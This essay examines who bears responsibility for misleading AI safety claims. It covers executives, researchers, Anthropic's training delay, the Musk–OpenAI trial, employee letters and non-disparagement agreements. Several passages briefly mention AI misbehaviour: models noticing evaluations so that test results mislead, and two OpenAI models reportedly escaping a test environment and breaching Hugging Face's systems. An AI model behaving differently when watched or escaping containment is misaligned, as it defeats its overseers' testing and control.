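An executive may say she did not know about the weakness. That excuses her only if she neither arranged her own ignorance nor should have known better. On Thompson's view, a critic need only show that mistakes of this kind were probable, as they are when people have strong incentives to finish quickly. The critic need not show that she should have expected this particular team's finding to go missing. The standard of care also depends on how much is at stake. An executive who has signed a prospectus warning that models may notice when they are being evaluated would struggle to say later that she had never thought a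 good test result might mislead.

AI executives most often excuse their decisions by saying they were compelled, usually by competition. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a captain who must throw his cargo overboard in a storm or lose the ship. The captain still chose how to respond to the storm, so a critic should ask which alternatives he really had. A chief executive may be unable to cancel a release, but she could probably delay it for a week and could certainly take a false sentence out of the system card. Competition is therefore a much weaker excuse for a misleading claim than for a risky release.

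If the executive had set up a sound system for reporting weaknesses and the internal team had deliberately hidden its finding from her, she would have a good excuse. She would still owe the public an explanation and a correction.

### Amodei's answer to Calvin

In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic publicly and at length. The press had obtained a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded first. He promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws, but defended its plan to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino had missed the draft's main problem. Nathan Calvin then asked more broadly what sort of company Anthropic was, and listed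 nine grievances from the past year.

Four of them concerned growth. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Claude now led 26% of the company's AI development tasks. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called these ordinary business and pointed out that they came before his call to slow frontier AI development.

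Amodei defended the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. Calvin considered the framework weaker and said it contained nothing binding about models the company uses only internally.

Amodei took responsibility for the letter to Congress about the security incidents, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled all three better. Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

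Amodei also listed decisions that he said had helped safety but hurt the company. He said Anthropic had supported California's frontier AI law when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He said it had also put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos model, clashed with the US Department of War, supported export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China, and recently given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei thought these decisions far outweighed the ones Calvin complained about. Mowshowitz agreed that they had hurt Anthropic, but suspected that other legitimate considerations had forced it to make several of them.

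The list is decent evidence about Amodei's motives, since a company that cared only about money would probably not have done all of it. It is a weaker answer to the particular complaints, because if a letter to Congress misdescribed an incident, a costly decision about biology filters does not correct it. Amodei was more convincing when he suggested, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that the right rate of error is not zero. A company that never made a mistake might be too cautious even by its critics' standards, though they could still ask whether its errors tend to favour its own interests.

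Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, was wary of leaders who "take responsibility". He observed that they usually suffer few consequences, at least in politics, and that the search for anyone else responsible often stops there. Some of this worry applies to Amodei's reply. He accepted responsibility for the letter, but that does not settle who drafted its account of the incidents, who checked it, or what they knew. Still, he went beyond the ritual of taking responsibility by separating the errors he accepted from the decisions he defended, which gave critics something definite to dispute. He also told Calvin that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day.

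### A training delay in the chief executive's name

Amodei published two essays on slowing AI development that autumn. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared in September. It proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators (outside experts with roughly the access of an employee), that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its rivals.

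In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation and announced what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

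Anthropic had delayed one training run by six weeks without stopping its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The group thought this was a slight underestimate.

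Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they were measuring different things. Six weeks is a large part of a company's lead over its rivals, so the delay could set Anthropic back a lot while giving everyone else little extra time. Readers who judge the safety benefit by the size of Anthropic's sacrifice will overestimate the benefit.

Another of Amodei's commitments got less attention but may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept this up for as long as AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities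 to safety.

Because Amodei announced the delay in his own name, critics have someone to question. In January a reporter can ask him whether Anthropic kept to the delay and whether its security and alignment had improved enough. The second question will be harder to answer, because the paragraph announcing the delay mentions "a higher standard" without giving a test for it. Mowshowitz (2026) made a related complaint about the essay's opening in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thought Amodei asserted without argument that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

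### What Altman and Brockman wrote

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested its leaders' words in court. Musk had helped found OpenAI and, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), put in $38 million in its first years. Taha's *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (2026) reported that he accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company of abandoning its mission to benefit humanity and turning it into a for-profit corporation. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

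During a three-week trial in Oakland, California, lawyers showed the court emails, text messages and diary entries (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The evidence included Brockman's private notes. Musk needed this material to show that Altman's and Brockman's communications with him around OpenAI's founding had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use assets for a charitable purpose, and that the two men had later violated it. The judge and jury had to decide both questions (Fortune, 2026).

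Some of the remedies Musk sought would have directly affected OpenAI's leaders. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit business. Musk also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft, its investor and co-defendant, to hand over as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict the same day and dismissed his claims. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, the trial ended without a decision on the merits. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether Altman and Brockman broke a promise.

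Even so, the evidence illustrates a reason to look at individuals. A company's official records will rarely show that it never meant to keep a commitment, but its leaders' private notes from the time might. These notes need careful reading, because people write down passing doubts as well as settled intentions, and an opponent will pick out the most damaging lines. Executives may also stop keeping diaries if they come to expect lawyers to read them.

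### The duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he wrote that AI executives regularly acknowledge a sizeable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than the competition. He was unsure whether that makes it moral to build the technology, or whether being paid billions changes the answer. But he was confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence also takes on a greater one, "to do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*".

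An executive who says that the AI race leaves her no better option is using the race to justify what she does. If she makes little effort to end it, or profits from it and lets it continue, it becomes hard to believe that she regards it as a regrettable necessity. Even readers who accept her excuse in principle then have some reason to hold her responsible.

The excuse is also weaker than it sounds. In an invented example, a careless company would build superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a careful one with a 10% chance. If both build it and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%. The careful company has therefore raised the risk from 20% to 28% by joining. To keep the total at 20%, it would have to reduce its rival's risk to about 11%. If only the first superintelligence matters, and each company is equally likely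 to build it, joining instead lowers the risk to 15%.

Amodei's case rests on Anthropic improving its rivals, rather than on being more careful than they are. In the "race to the top" he describes, rivals copy Anthropic's published safety methods and have to match its practices to compete for staff. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. If the effect is large enough, Anthropic's presence could reduce the total risk. The defence therefore depends on the size of the effect, which the recruits' stories are not enough to measure.

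The duty also applies to candour. In a television interview in September, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares complained that Amodei instead insisted that Jacob Coxon's resignation was not mainly about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost at once. Soares wrote that the closest Amodei came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei may have meant that good choices can make the risk small, as he argued in his second essay. But a leader who wants governments to act has a strong reason to answer Cooper's question plainly.

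Eleven days after Soares's article, Amodei proposed laws that would let the US government block dangerous models, and announced the training delay. This is an attempt to change the circumstances, but whether it is everything in his power depends partly on what would work. Lifland welcomed many of the proposals but argued that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement that includes China. Amodei rejects a pause. "Everything in your power" is also a standard that few people meet in any job. A more workable version might require leaders to support restrictions on their own companies and accept some loss of position to get them.

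### Boards, rivals and luck

Leaders have less freedom than their titles suggest. According to Fortune (2026), Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. A board can dismiss a chief executive who gives up too much revenue. But OpenAI's board had less control over its chief executive than its formal powers implied. It removed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

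Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee, described a subtler constraint in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He wrote that he was confident Amodei was driven by an immense care for the world, but was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. If staff believe their company is the most likely to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. On this account, the leaders feel compelled partly by their own belief about why the company should exist, which is a poor excuse because they can revise it. The six-week delay also suggests that they have more room to slow down than the talk of a race implies.

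Hindsight also makes it hard to judge executives fairly, because one team's warning among hundreds looks obvious after a disaster. Suppose a chief executive approves ten releases, each with a 5% chance of a serious failure. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The outcome alone would not show whether she had judged well. A fair critic would ask whether a 5% risk was acceptable each time, and whether she told the people exposed to it. Records from before the release can help answer this. So can Thompson's question about whether a competent official would have expected mistakes of that kind, since it doesn't require the executive to have predicted the particular failure.

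### Personalities and institutions

The Musk trial shows how attention to individuals can crowd out other issues. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that text messages between Altman and a former OpenAI executive became memes and the subject of parody songs. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, called the trial "a funny microcosm" of a moment when for-profit companies run by people like Musk and Altman, not governments, develop such an important technology. A verdict on the merits for either side would still have left AI development to such companies.

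Much misconduct may also have causes other than bad character. In *Restoring Responsibility*, Thompson saw no good reason to think leaders in general had become more corrupt, and thought most business leaders were more public-spirited than their predecessors. Zarkesh similarly describes well-meaning people at Anthropic drifting in a direction that worried him. Replacing them with other well-meaning people might change little.

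But leaving individuals out can hide institutional faults too. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame. One of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson thought the omission weakened the commission's proposals for reform. The commissioners wrote, for example, that "information was not shared", without identifying who had failed to share it. A reader could not tell which jobs needed redesigning, or whether the people in them had been careless or had lacked the authority to act.

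Thompson also accepts that individual blame has a limit, because after a large disaster everyone's errors added together may still seem small beside the harm. His solution is to make particular people responsible for the organisation's design. Executives who know that a procedure is likely to produce false safety claims, and have the power to change it but do not, are responsible for the results even if they never saw the claims.

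He would also appoint overseers to watch for such faults, who would need both independence and inside knowledge. It is hard to have both, because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators will face this problem. But if they report a fault to the chief executive, she can no longer say that nobody told her.

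## The case for holding researchers and other staff responsible

Researchers and engineers train the models and run the tests, so they often know that a safety claim is wrong before anyone else does. Executives usually learn of a fault because someone more junior chose to report it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that without effective government oversight, staff are "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public" (quoted in The Hill). If so, staff who knew that a claim was false and kept quiet should have to explain why.

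Most researchers and other staff have an easy excuse. Hundreds of people work on a large model, and almost any of them could truthfully say it would have turned out much the same without their help.

### Taking part in what others do

In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), a chapter of his book *Complicity*, the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of people shared this excuse. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 8,000 crewmen in 1,000 aircraft started a firestorm that killed about 35,000 civilians and did nothing to hasten victory. Just as many people would have died if 999 aircraft had flown. O'Hare's *Was Dresden a war crime?* gives 772 bombers and 25,000 dead, but the argument works with either set of figures.

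People normally assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled it. By that standard, none of the crewmen on the Dresden raid was accountable for the firestorm. Kutz replaced both assumptions with the Complicity Principle, which holds that anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018). The intention to do one's part in something shared links the person to the harm. If one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, each goes shopping because of the picnic, even though neither purchase is enough to make one. In the same way, a navigator plotted a course to Dresden because of the raid.

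Accountability in this sense is milder than guilt for killing. Levine thought nobody should accuse a crewman of homicide, but that each crewman owed regret and self-scrutiny, which someone at home in Iowa did not. In Kutz's view, anyone who participates owes some response, and what they owe depends on their position and on who is asking.

Kutz expected employees to deny that they take part in what their employers do. One of his examples is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them end up in land mines. Another is Miriam, a pacifist whose university laboratory does research for the US Defense Department. She says "I only work in the lab", but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the department's larger project. Pauer-Studer thinks this reply relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well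 that they feel no tension. She would ask instead whether an employee's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution that employs her. A safety evaluator's claim that "I only run the tests" is incoherent in this sense if her company runs them to justify releases.

The principle applies to people who join in a wrong, which limits its use for safety claims. An engineer who joins a company to build AI does not thereby take part in every misleading sentence its press office writes. If the principle covered her, it would also cover the catering staff. Levine even applies it to shareholders who had no reason to know what their company was doing. If everyone on the payroll is accountable, a critic still needs a way to tell the serious cases from the trivial ones.

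### Grading three employees

The bioethicist Chiara Lepora and the political philosopher Robert Goodin provide one. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they first separate people who carry out a wrong together from people who only contribute to it. The getaway driver is one of the bank robbers, but someone who knowingly sold them the map is complicit. Complicity then comes in degrees. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes their grading as a formula:

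blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how serious the wrong itself is. Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew that the act they contributed to was wrong. Lepora and Goodin also count what the person could and should have found out. If any of these conditions fails completely, the person bears no responsibility and therefore no blame. Contribution depends mainly on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality, but also on how late in the chain of events the person acted and whether anyone could still undo the act. Centrality is the proportion of the ways the wrong might have happened, weighted by their probability, in which this person's act was necessary. Shared purpose is the extent to which the person wanted what the wrongdoers wanted.

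Lepora and Goodin also use centrality to analyze the bombing of Dresden differently than Kutz does. They argue that each crew's bombs might have been necessary, because other aircraft could have failed to arrive. For the same reason, a back-up assassin is complicit even if the first assassin's shot kills the target.

In the earlier example, a system card says a model's safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons, even though an internal team has already found a way around them. The wrong is publishing that sentence, and its badness can be set at 1. The remaining scores and the three employees are invented.

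A pretraining engineer helped build the model. Without the model there would be no system card, so her contribution is as large as it could be. But she bears no responsibility for the card's false sentence, because she had not heard of the weakness and had no reason to read the card.

A safety evaluator found the weakness and told her manager. Later she saw a draft of the card that included her other results but left this one out, and she said nothing. She knew everything she needed to, and only worry about her career held her back, so her responsibility is 0.8. If objecting would have had a 60% chance of getting the sentence corrected, her contribution is 0.6.

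A communications officer wrote the sentence from a summary and never asked the evaluators whether it was true. He should have asked, so he is about half responsible. His contribution is 0.8, because someone else might have introduced the same mistake.

| Employee | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety evaluator | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |
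| Communications officer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |

Nobody could measure these quantities to two decimal places, but the exercise is useful because it shows which facts would change the verdict. If the evaluator would have lost her visa along with her job, her responsibility might fall to 0.5 and her blame to 0.30, which is less than the officer's. If she had objected in writing and been overruled, she would bear little blame. If the officer had known that the sentence was false, he would no longer be an accomplice, because he would have committed the wrong himself by writing it.

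The ranking also depends on which wrong the critic has in mind. If the charge is that the company was reckless to train the model at all, the engineer is closely involved and the communications officer hardly at all. Reagle contrasts a researcher who improves face recognition in general, and so contributes to later abuses, with consultants who join an oppressive regime in its abuse by installing a tracking system for it. An engineer who trains the model in question is more like the consultants.

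A researcher at an AI company probably knows about the danger, too. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the comments that AI company employees left when they signed the July letter on pacing AI development. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that a rapid acceleration in capabilities "might be dangerous for society". A member of OpenAI's pretraining staff felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. A Google employee worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely.

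These comments are evidence that the writers know the risk, but not that they think their own work is wrong. Many believe that one company stopping alone would achieve little. Blaming them more than colleagues who said nothing would also be perverse, because those colleagues could and should have known the same things.

### "Someone else would do it"

The engineer might reply that another engineer would have trained the same model. Thompson's answer to executives was that everyone in line for the job could use this excuse. That is a good reason not to excuse them all, but it does not show what the engineer would achieve by refusing.

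Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) considered how a scientist might use the defence in its title to justify taking a job in a weapons laboratory. Glover admitted that the defence is very hard to dispute if one judges actions mainly by their consequences. He also noticed that people combine several arguments when they use it, and he examined each separately.

Glover argued that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total, so people can't excuse their part in it by saying their share is too small to matter. He imagined 100 armed bandits who come upon 100 villagers, each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take all the lunches, so each has in effect stolen one. On Levine's figures for the bombing of Dresden, dividing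 35,000 deaths among 8,000 crewmen in the same way gives each a share of more than four deaths.

Dividing the harm among the bandits does not answer the other argument, that someone else will do it anyway. If a spare bandit is waiting to take the same beans, refusing saves none of them. Glover replied that people tend to overlook the side effects of refusing. The replacement may be less able or less willing. Refusing also affects other people, since acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He did not think people should avoid taking part in harm whatever the consequences, so his reply would be much weaker if the side effects were negligible.

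Companies also seldom fully replace a candidate who refuses a job. They usually have to offer more money to attract someone else, and at the higher pay they hire slightly fewer people. In a simple model of supply and demand, each refusal reduces employment by d/(d + s) workers, where d is how strongly employers respond to pay and s is how strongly candidates do. That is half a worker if d and s are equal, and three quarters if candidates are scarce and s is only a third of d. Experienced pretraining engineers are scarce, so their refusals probably have a larger effect than most.

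The defence is awkward for people who join a company to make it safer, because if anyone else would have done the same work, they do no good there either. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, avoided this problem by considering people who take ethically doubtful jobs and give their pay away, since a replacement would probably keep the money. Safety-minded staff usually argue instead that a replacement would do the same harm but care less about the danger. That may be true, but their defence then depends on how they act on that concern once they are inside.

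### Safety research at a company that may do harm

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen argued that safety researchers should not join companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He believed that methods for containing models could not keep up with the models' growing complexity, and that research on controlling a model also helps the company sell it. Managers can move researchers to product work they never agreed to do. He also accused the companies of "safety-washing", saying that looking serious about safety helps them recruit idealists and lobby politicians.

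The charge of safety-washing is the most directly relevant to safety claims. A researcher may publish only accurate papers and still help to create a misleading impression of the company. A staff member of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that listed jobs at AI companies, replied that the organisation disagreed, and that working at these companies could be the best step for some of its readers, even in roles outside safety.

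The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a longer defence in November 2025, when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thought Anthropic might play an important part in the disaster. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

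He nevertheless thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, although he was less sure of this than he would have liked. A frontier company can share evidence of danger and support regulation in ways outsiders cannot, and the AI industry seemed worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he did not consider this decisive, because he could be right to work there even if Anthropic did more harm than good, provided his own work did good.

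He and Kutz disagree here. Suppose that 100 safety researchers at a company each do 1 unit of good through their research. Together they also give the company a reputation for care that does 150 units of harm, and the reputation survives unless most of them leave. A researcher who leaves alone sacrifices 1 unit of good and changes nothing else, but if all of them leave, the world gains 50. So each has a good reason to stay, even though it would be better if they all left. Ellen similarly said that it can be limiting to treat the choice as an individual decision. On Kutz's principle, each researcher shares responsibility for the harm the group does, so it matters a great deal whether the company is harmful overall.

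With different numbers, staying could just as easily be the better choice. If the researchers' reputation did only 50 units of harm, the group as a whole would do good, as would each member. Nobody has measured either effect. Lepora and Goodin would allow for a mixed verdict, because they think contributing to a wrong can be the lesser evil. In Reagle's summary, they still want the contributor to recognise it as an evil and not to use pure intentions as an excuse.

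Carlsmith dealt with the problem of reputation partly by writing the post. He listed ways his views differed from those typical at Anthropic, said he would not consider himself obliged to defend the company, and intended to stay financially able to leave. He also settled before joining that Anthropic must approve writing about his work there, but that he can write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to resign. Few new employees can negotiate such terms, and a reader who sees only that another respected philosopher has joined Anthropic will miss these caveats.

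### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman described the choices open to unhappy members of an organisation in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice a chance to work. But leaders listen more carefully to a critic who might leave, so unconditional loyalty weakens voice. Exit also has a drawback, because the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation loses its best critics.

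Hirschman also considered organisations whose failures harm people whether or not they belong. His example was American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. They thought the policy would be worse without them, and felt more necessary as it deteriorated. Their superiors could cast them as the official doubters, whose objections everyone expected and discounted. Safety researchers are in much the same position, since quitting an AI company does not protect anyone from superintelligence. For them, leaving does the most good when they also exercise voice by explaining publicly why they left.

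Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 shows how little an explanation can convey. Sharma, who had led the company's Safeguards Research Team and worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, left hoping to study poetry. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* called his letter "painfully devoid of specifics". In it, Sharma warned that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, in wider society and at Anthropic, where he said staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

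Sharma did not accuse Anthropic of making a false claim, and he may have had none in mind. He was entitled to leave for personal reasons and to be discreet about his colleagues. But a reporter or legislator who read his letter would not have known what to ask Anthropic. Coxon's resignation seven months later started a substantive argument because he said what he thought was wrong at each company.

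Employees who stay at their companies can speak out together. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026, warned that AI capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The letter appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. By akrolsmir's count, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the letter on 2 August.

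The signatories were still small minorities of their labs' staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quoted an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were well represented, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

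The statement is an odd example of voice. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Signing therefore took less courage than opposing management would have, and it put little pressure on the companies. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post contrasted the statement with the letter in which OpenAI's staff pressed their board to bring Altman back, which worked because it was aimed at the people in charge.

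Nate Soares welcomed the statement but called it "softpedaling". He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing would not begin by saying it could dramatically improve commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was softer than the situation warranted, but defended it as about as candid as it could be without losing signatures. That defence is reasonable for a joint statement. It does not apply to what the signatories say individually, and several of them were much blunter in their own comments.

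Some people want safety researchers who think the AI race is reckless to say so publicly whenever they discuss their work. Otherwise listeners hear them talk cheerfully about technical matters and conclude that they have the problem under control. The usual reply is that a researcher who embarrasses her employer may lose permission to speak to the press, and perhaps also her influence over technical decisions, which may matter more than an interview. Large companies routinely restrict what staff say to the press, so such rules are not strong evidence that a company neglects safety.

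Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different duties. A researcher who spends her time on experiments has no general obligation to campaign. But if she goes on a podcast to describe her company's safety work, she should not leave listeners believing that she finds the overall risk acceptable when she does not, an impression she can correct in one sentence. Hubinger's posts in September suggest that staff at Anthropic can say such things and keep their jobs. An engineer outside the safety teams may be even better placed to say them, because a warning is harder to dismiss when giving warnings is not part of the speaker's job.

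### Agreements not to criticise

Sometimes employees have promised to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. Those who signed could not disclose that the agreement existed, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, said he had refused to sign even though the equity made up most of his family's wealth.

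Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the provision should not have been in any document, that he had not known about it but should have, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents containing such terms, though this does not show that he had read or remembered the clause. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard departure papers and released former employees from their existing obligations unless the company had made the same promise in return.

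That summer Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic had used similar agreements and also kept them confidential. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, answered that some past severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said Anthropic had removed them after coming to see their routine use as conflicting with its mission. He added that former employees who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. On these accounts, OpenAI's case was more serious because it had put equity that people had already earned at risk.

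Agreements that stop former staff from criticising a company make their silence less informative. Suppose that half of a company's former employees have serious worries about safety, and that a worried person who is free to speak does so half the time. Someone who stays silent then has a one in three chance of being worried, so their silence is mildly reassuring. If an agreement reduces the chance of speaking to 5%, the chance that a silent person is worried is about 49%, close to the original 50%. A secret agreement is worse than an open one, because outsiders will go on treating silence as reassuring. Praise also becomes weaker evidence, since former staff can still compliment the company but not criticise it.

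Former employees who signed may still be partly responsible for what they did not say, since Kokotajlo showed that refusing was possible. But it would be harsh to expect most people to give up the bulk of their savings. That financial pressure, which the people who wrote the terms did not face, made the signers' silence less voluntary on Lepora and Goodin's scale.

Ending these agreements does not free staff to say everything. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies, and whistleblower laws protect only certain kinds of disclosure. Staff also face informal pressures, some of which Carlsmith expected even under his generous terms. Nearly a quarter of the people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of its first day withheld their names, although Anthropic and OpenAI supported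 it. Some may simply value their privacy. But if so many were cautious about a statement their employers supported, outsiders should not assume that staff who stay silent about a disputed system card agree with it.

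## The case for fixing the system instead of assigning blame

Staff who expect punishment for a mistake have a good reason to hide it. Many researchers who study accidents in aviation, medicine and industry think this is a general problem with blame. An organisation that looks for someone to blame learns less about its own faults, and dismissing someone usually leaves the conditions that led to the accident in place. If AI companies work the same way, looking for someone to answer for a false safety claim could make another one more likely.

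### Accidents without culprits

The British psychologist James Reason made this argument in "Human Error: Models and Management" (2000). Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug. A hospital taking what Reason called the person approach would blame her carelessness and retrain or discipline her. A hospital taking the system approach, which he preferred, would assume that people make mistakes and ask why nothing stopped this one. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes briefly line up. Some holes are active failures, such as the nurse's slip. Others are latent conditions, such as near-identical packaging or understaffing, which designers and managers may have created years earlier.

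Latent conditions matter because they can weaken every check at once. If three independent checks each miss one error in ten, one error in a thousand gets past all three. If a tight deadline makes each check miss three in ten, 27 in a thousand get through. Moving the deadline might lower that rate, but dismissing whoever made the latest error would not.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), advised investigators to assume that what people did made sense to them at the time, given what they knew and were trying to achieve. What made sense to them will probably make sense to their replacements. This applies to the invented system card that left out a known weakness. If a communications officer can publish a summary without asking the people who ran the tests, his successor will eventually do the same.

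Neither Reason nor Dekker wanted organisations to forgive everything. In a just culture, managers excuse honest errors so that people will report them, but still punish recklessness. The version many hospitals use comes from the consultant David Marx, who sorted conduct by the choice a person made, regardless of the harm that followed. A nurse who misreads a label has made a human error, so her managers should console her and change the label. If she skips the barcode scan because the scanner is slow and everybody skips it, she has a risky habit. She doesn't see the danger, or thinks it is justified, so her managers should coach her and fix the scanner. But if she knows that a patient is allergic to a drug and gives it anyway to save time, she is reckless, and her managers should discipline her even if the patient is unharmed.

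Reason recommended asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the person achieves little. He reported that reviewers had found about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance to be blameless.

Dekker doubted that Marx's categories settle much. In *Just Culture* (2007) he pointed out that whoever decides which category applies often has an interest in the answer. A manager who calls the nurse reckless may be avoiding questions about the scanner. An AI company that investigates itself has a similar conflict of interest and may be tempted to call its own recklessness an honest error.

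### What protection from blame achieves

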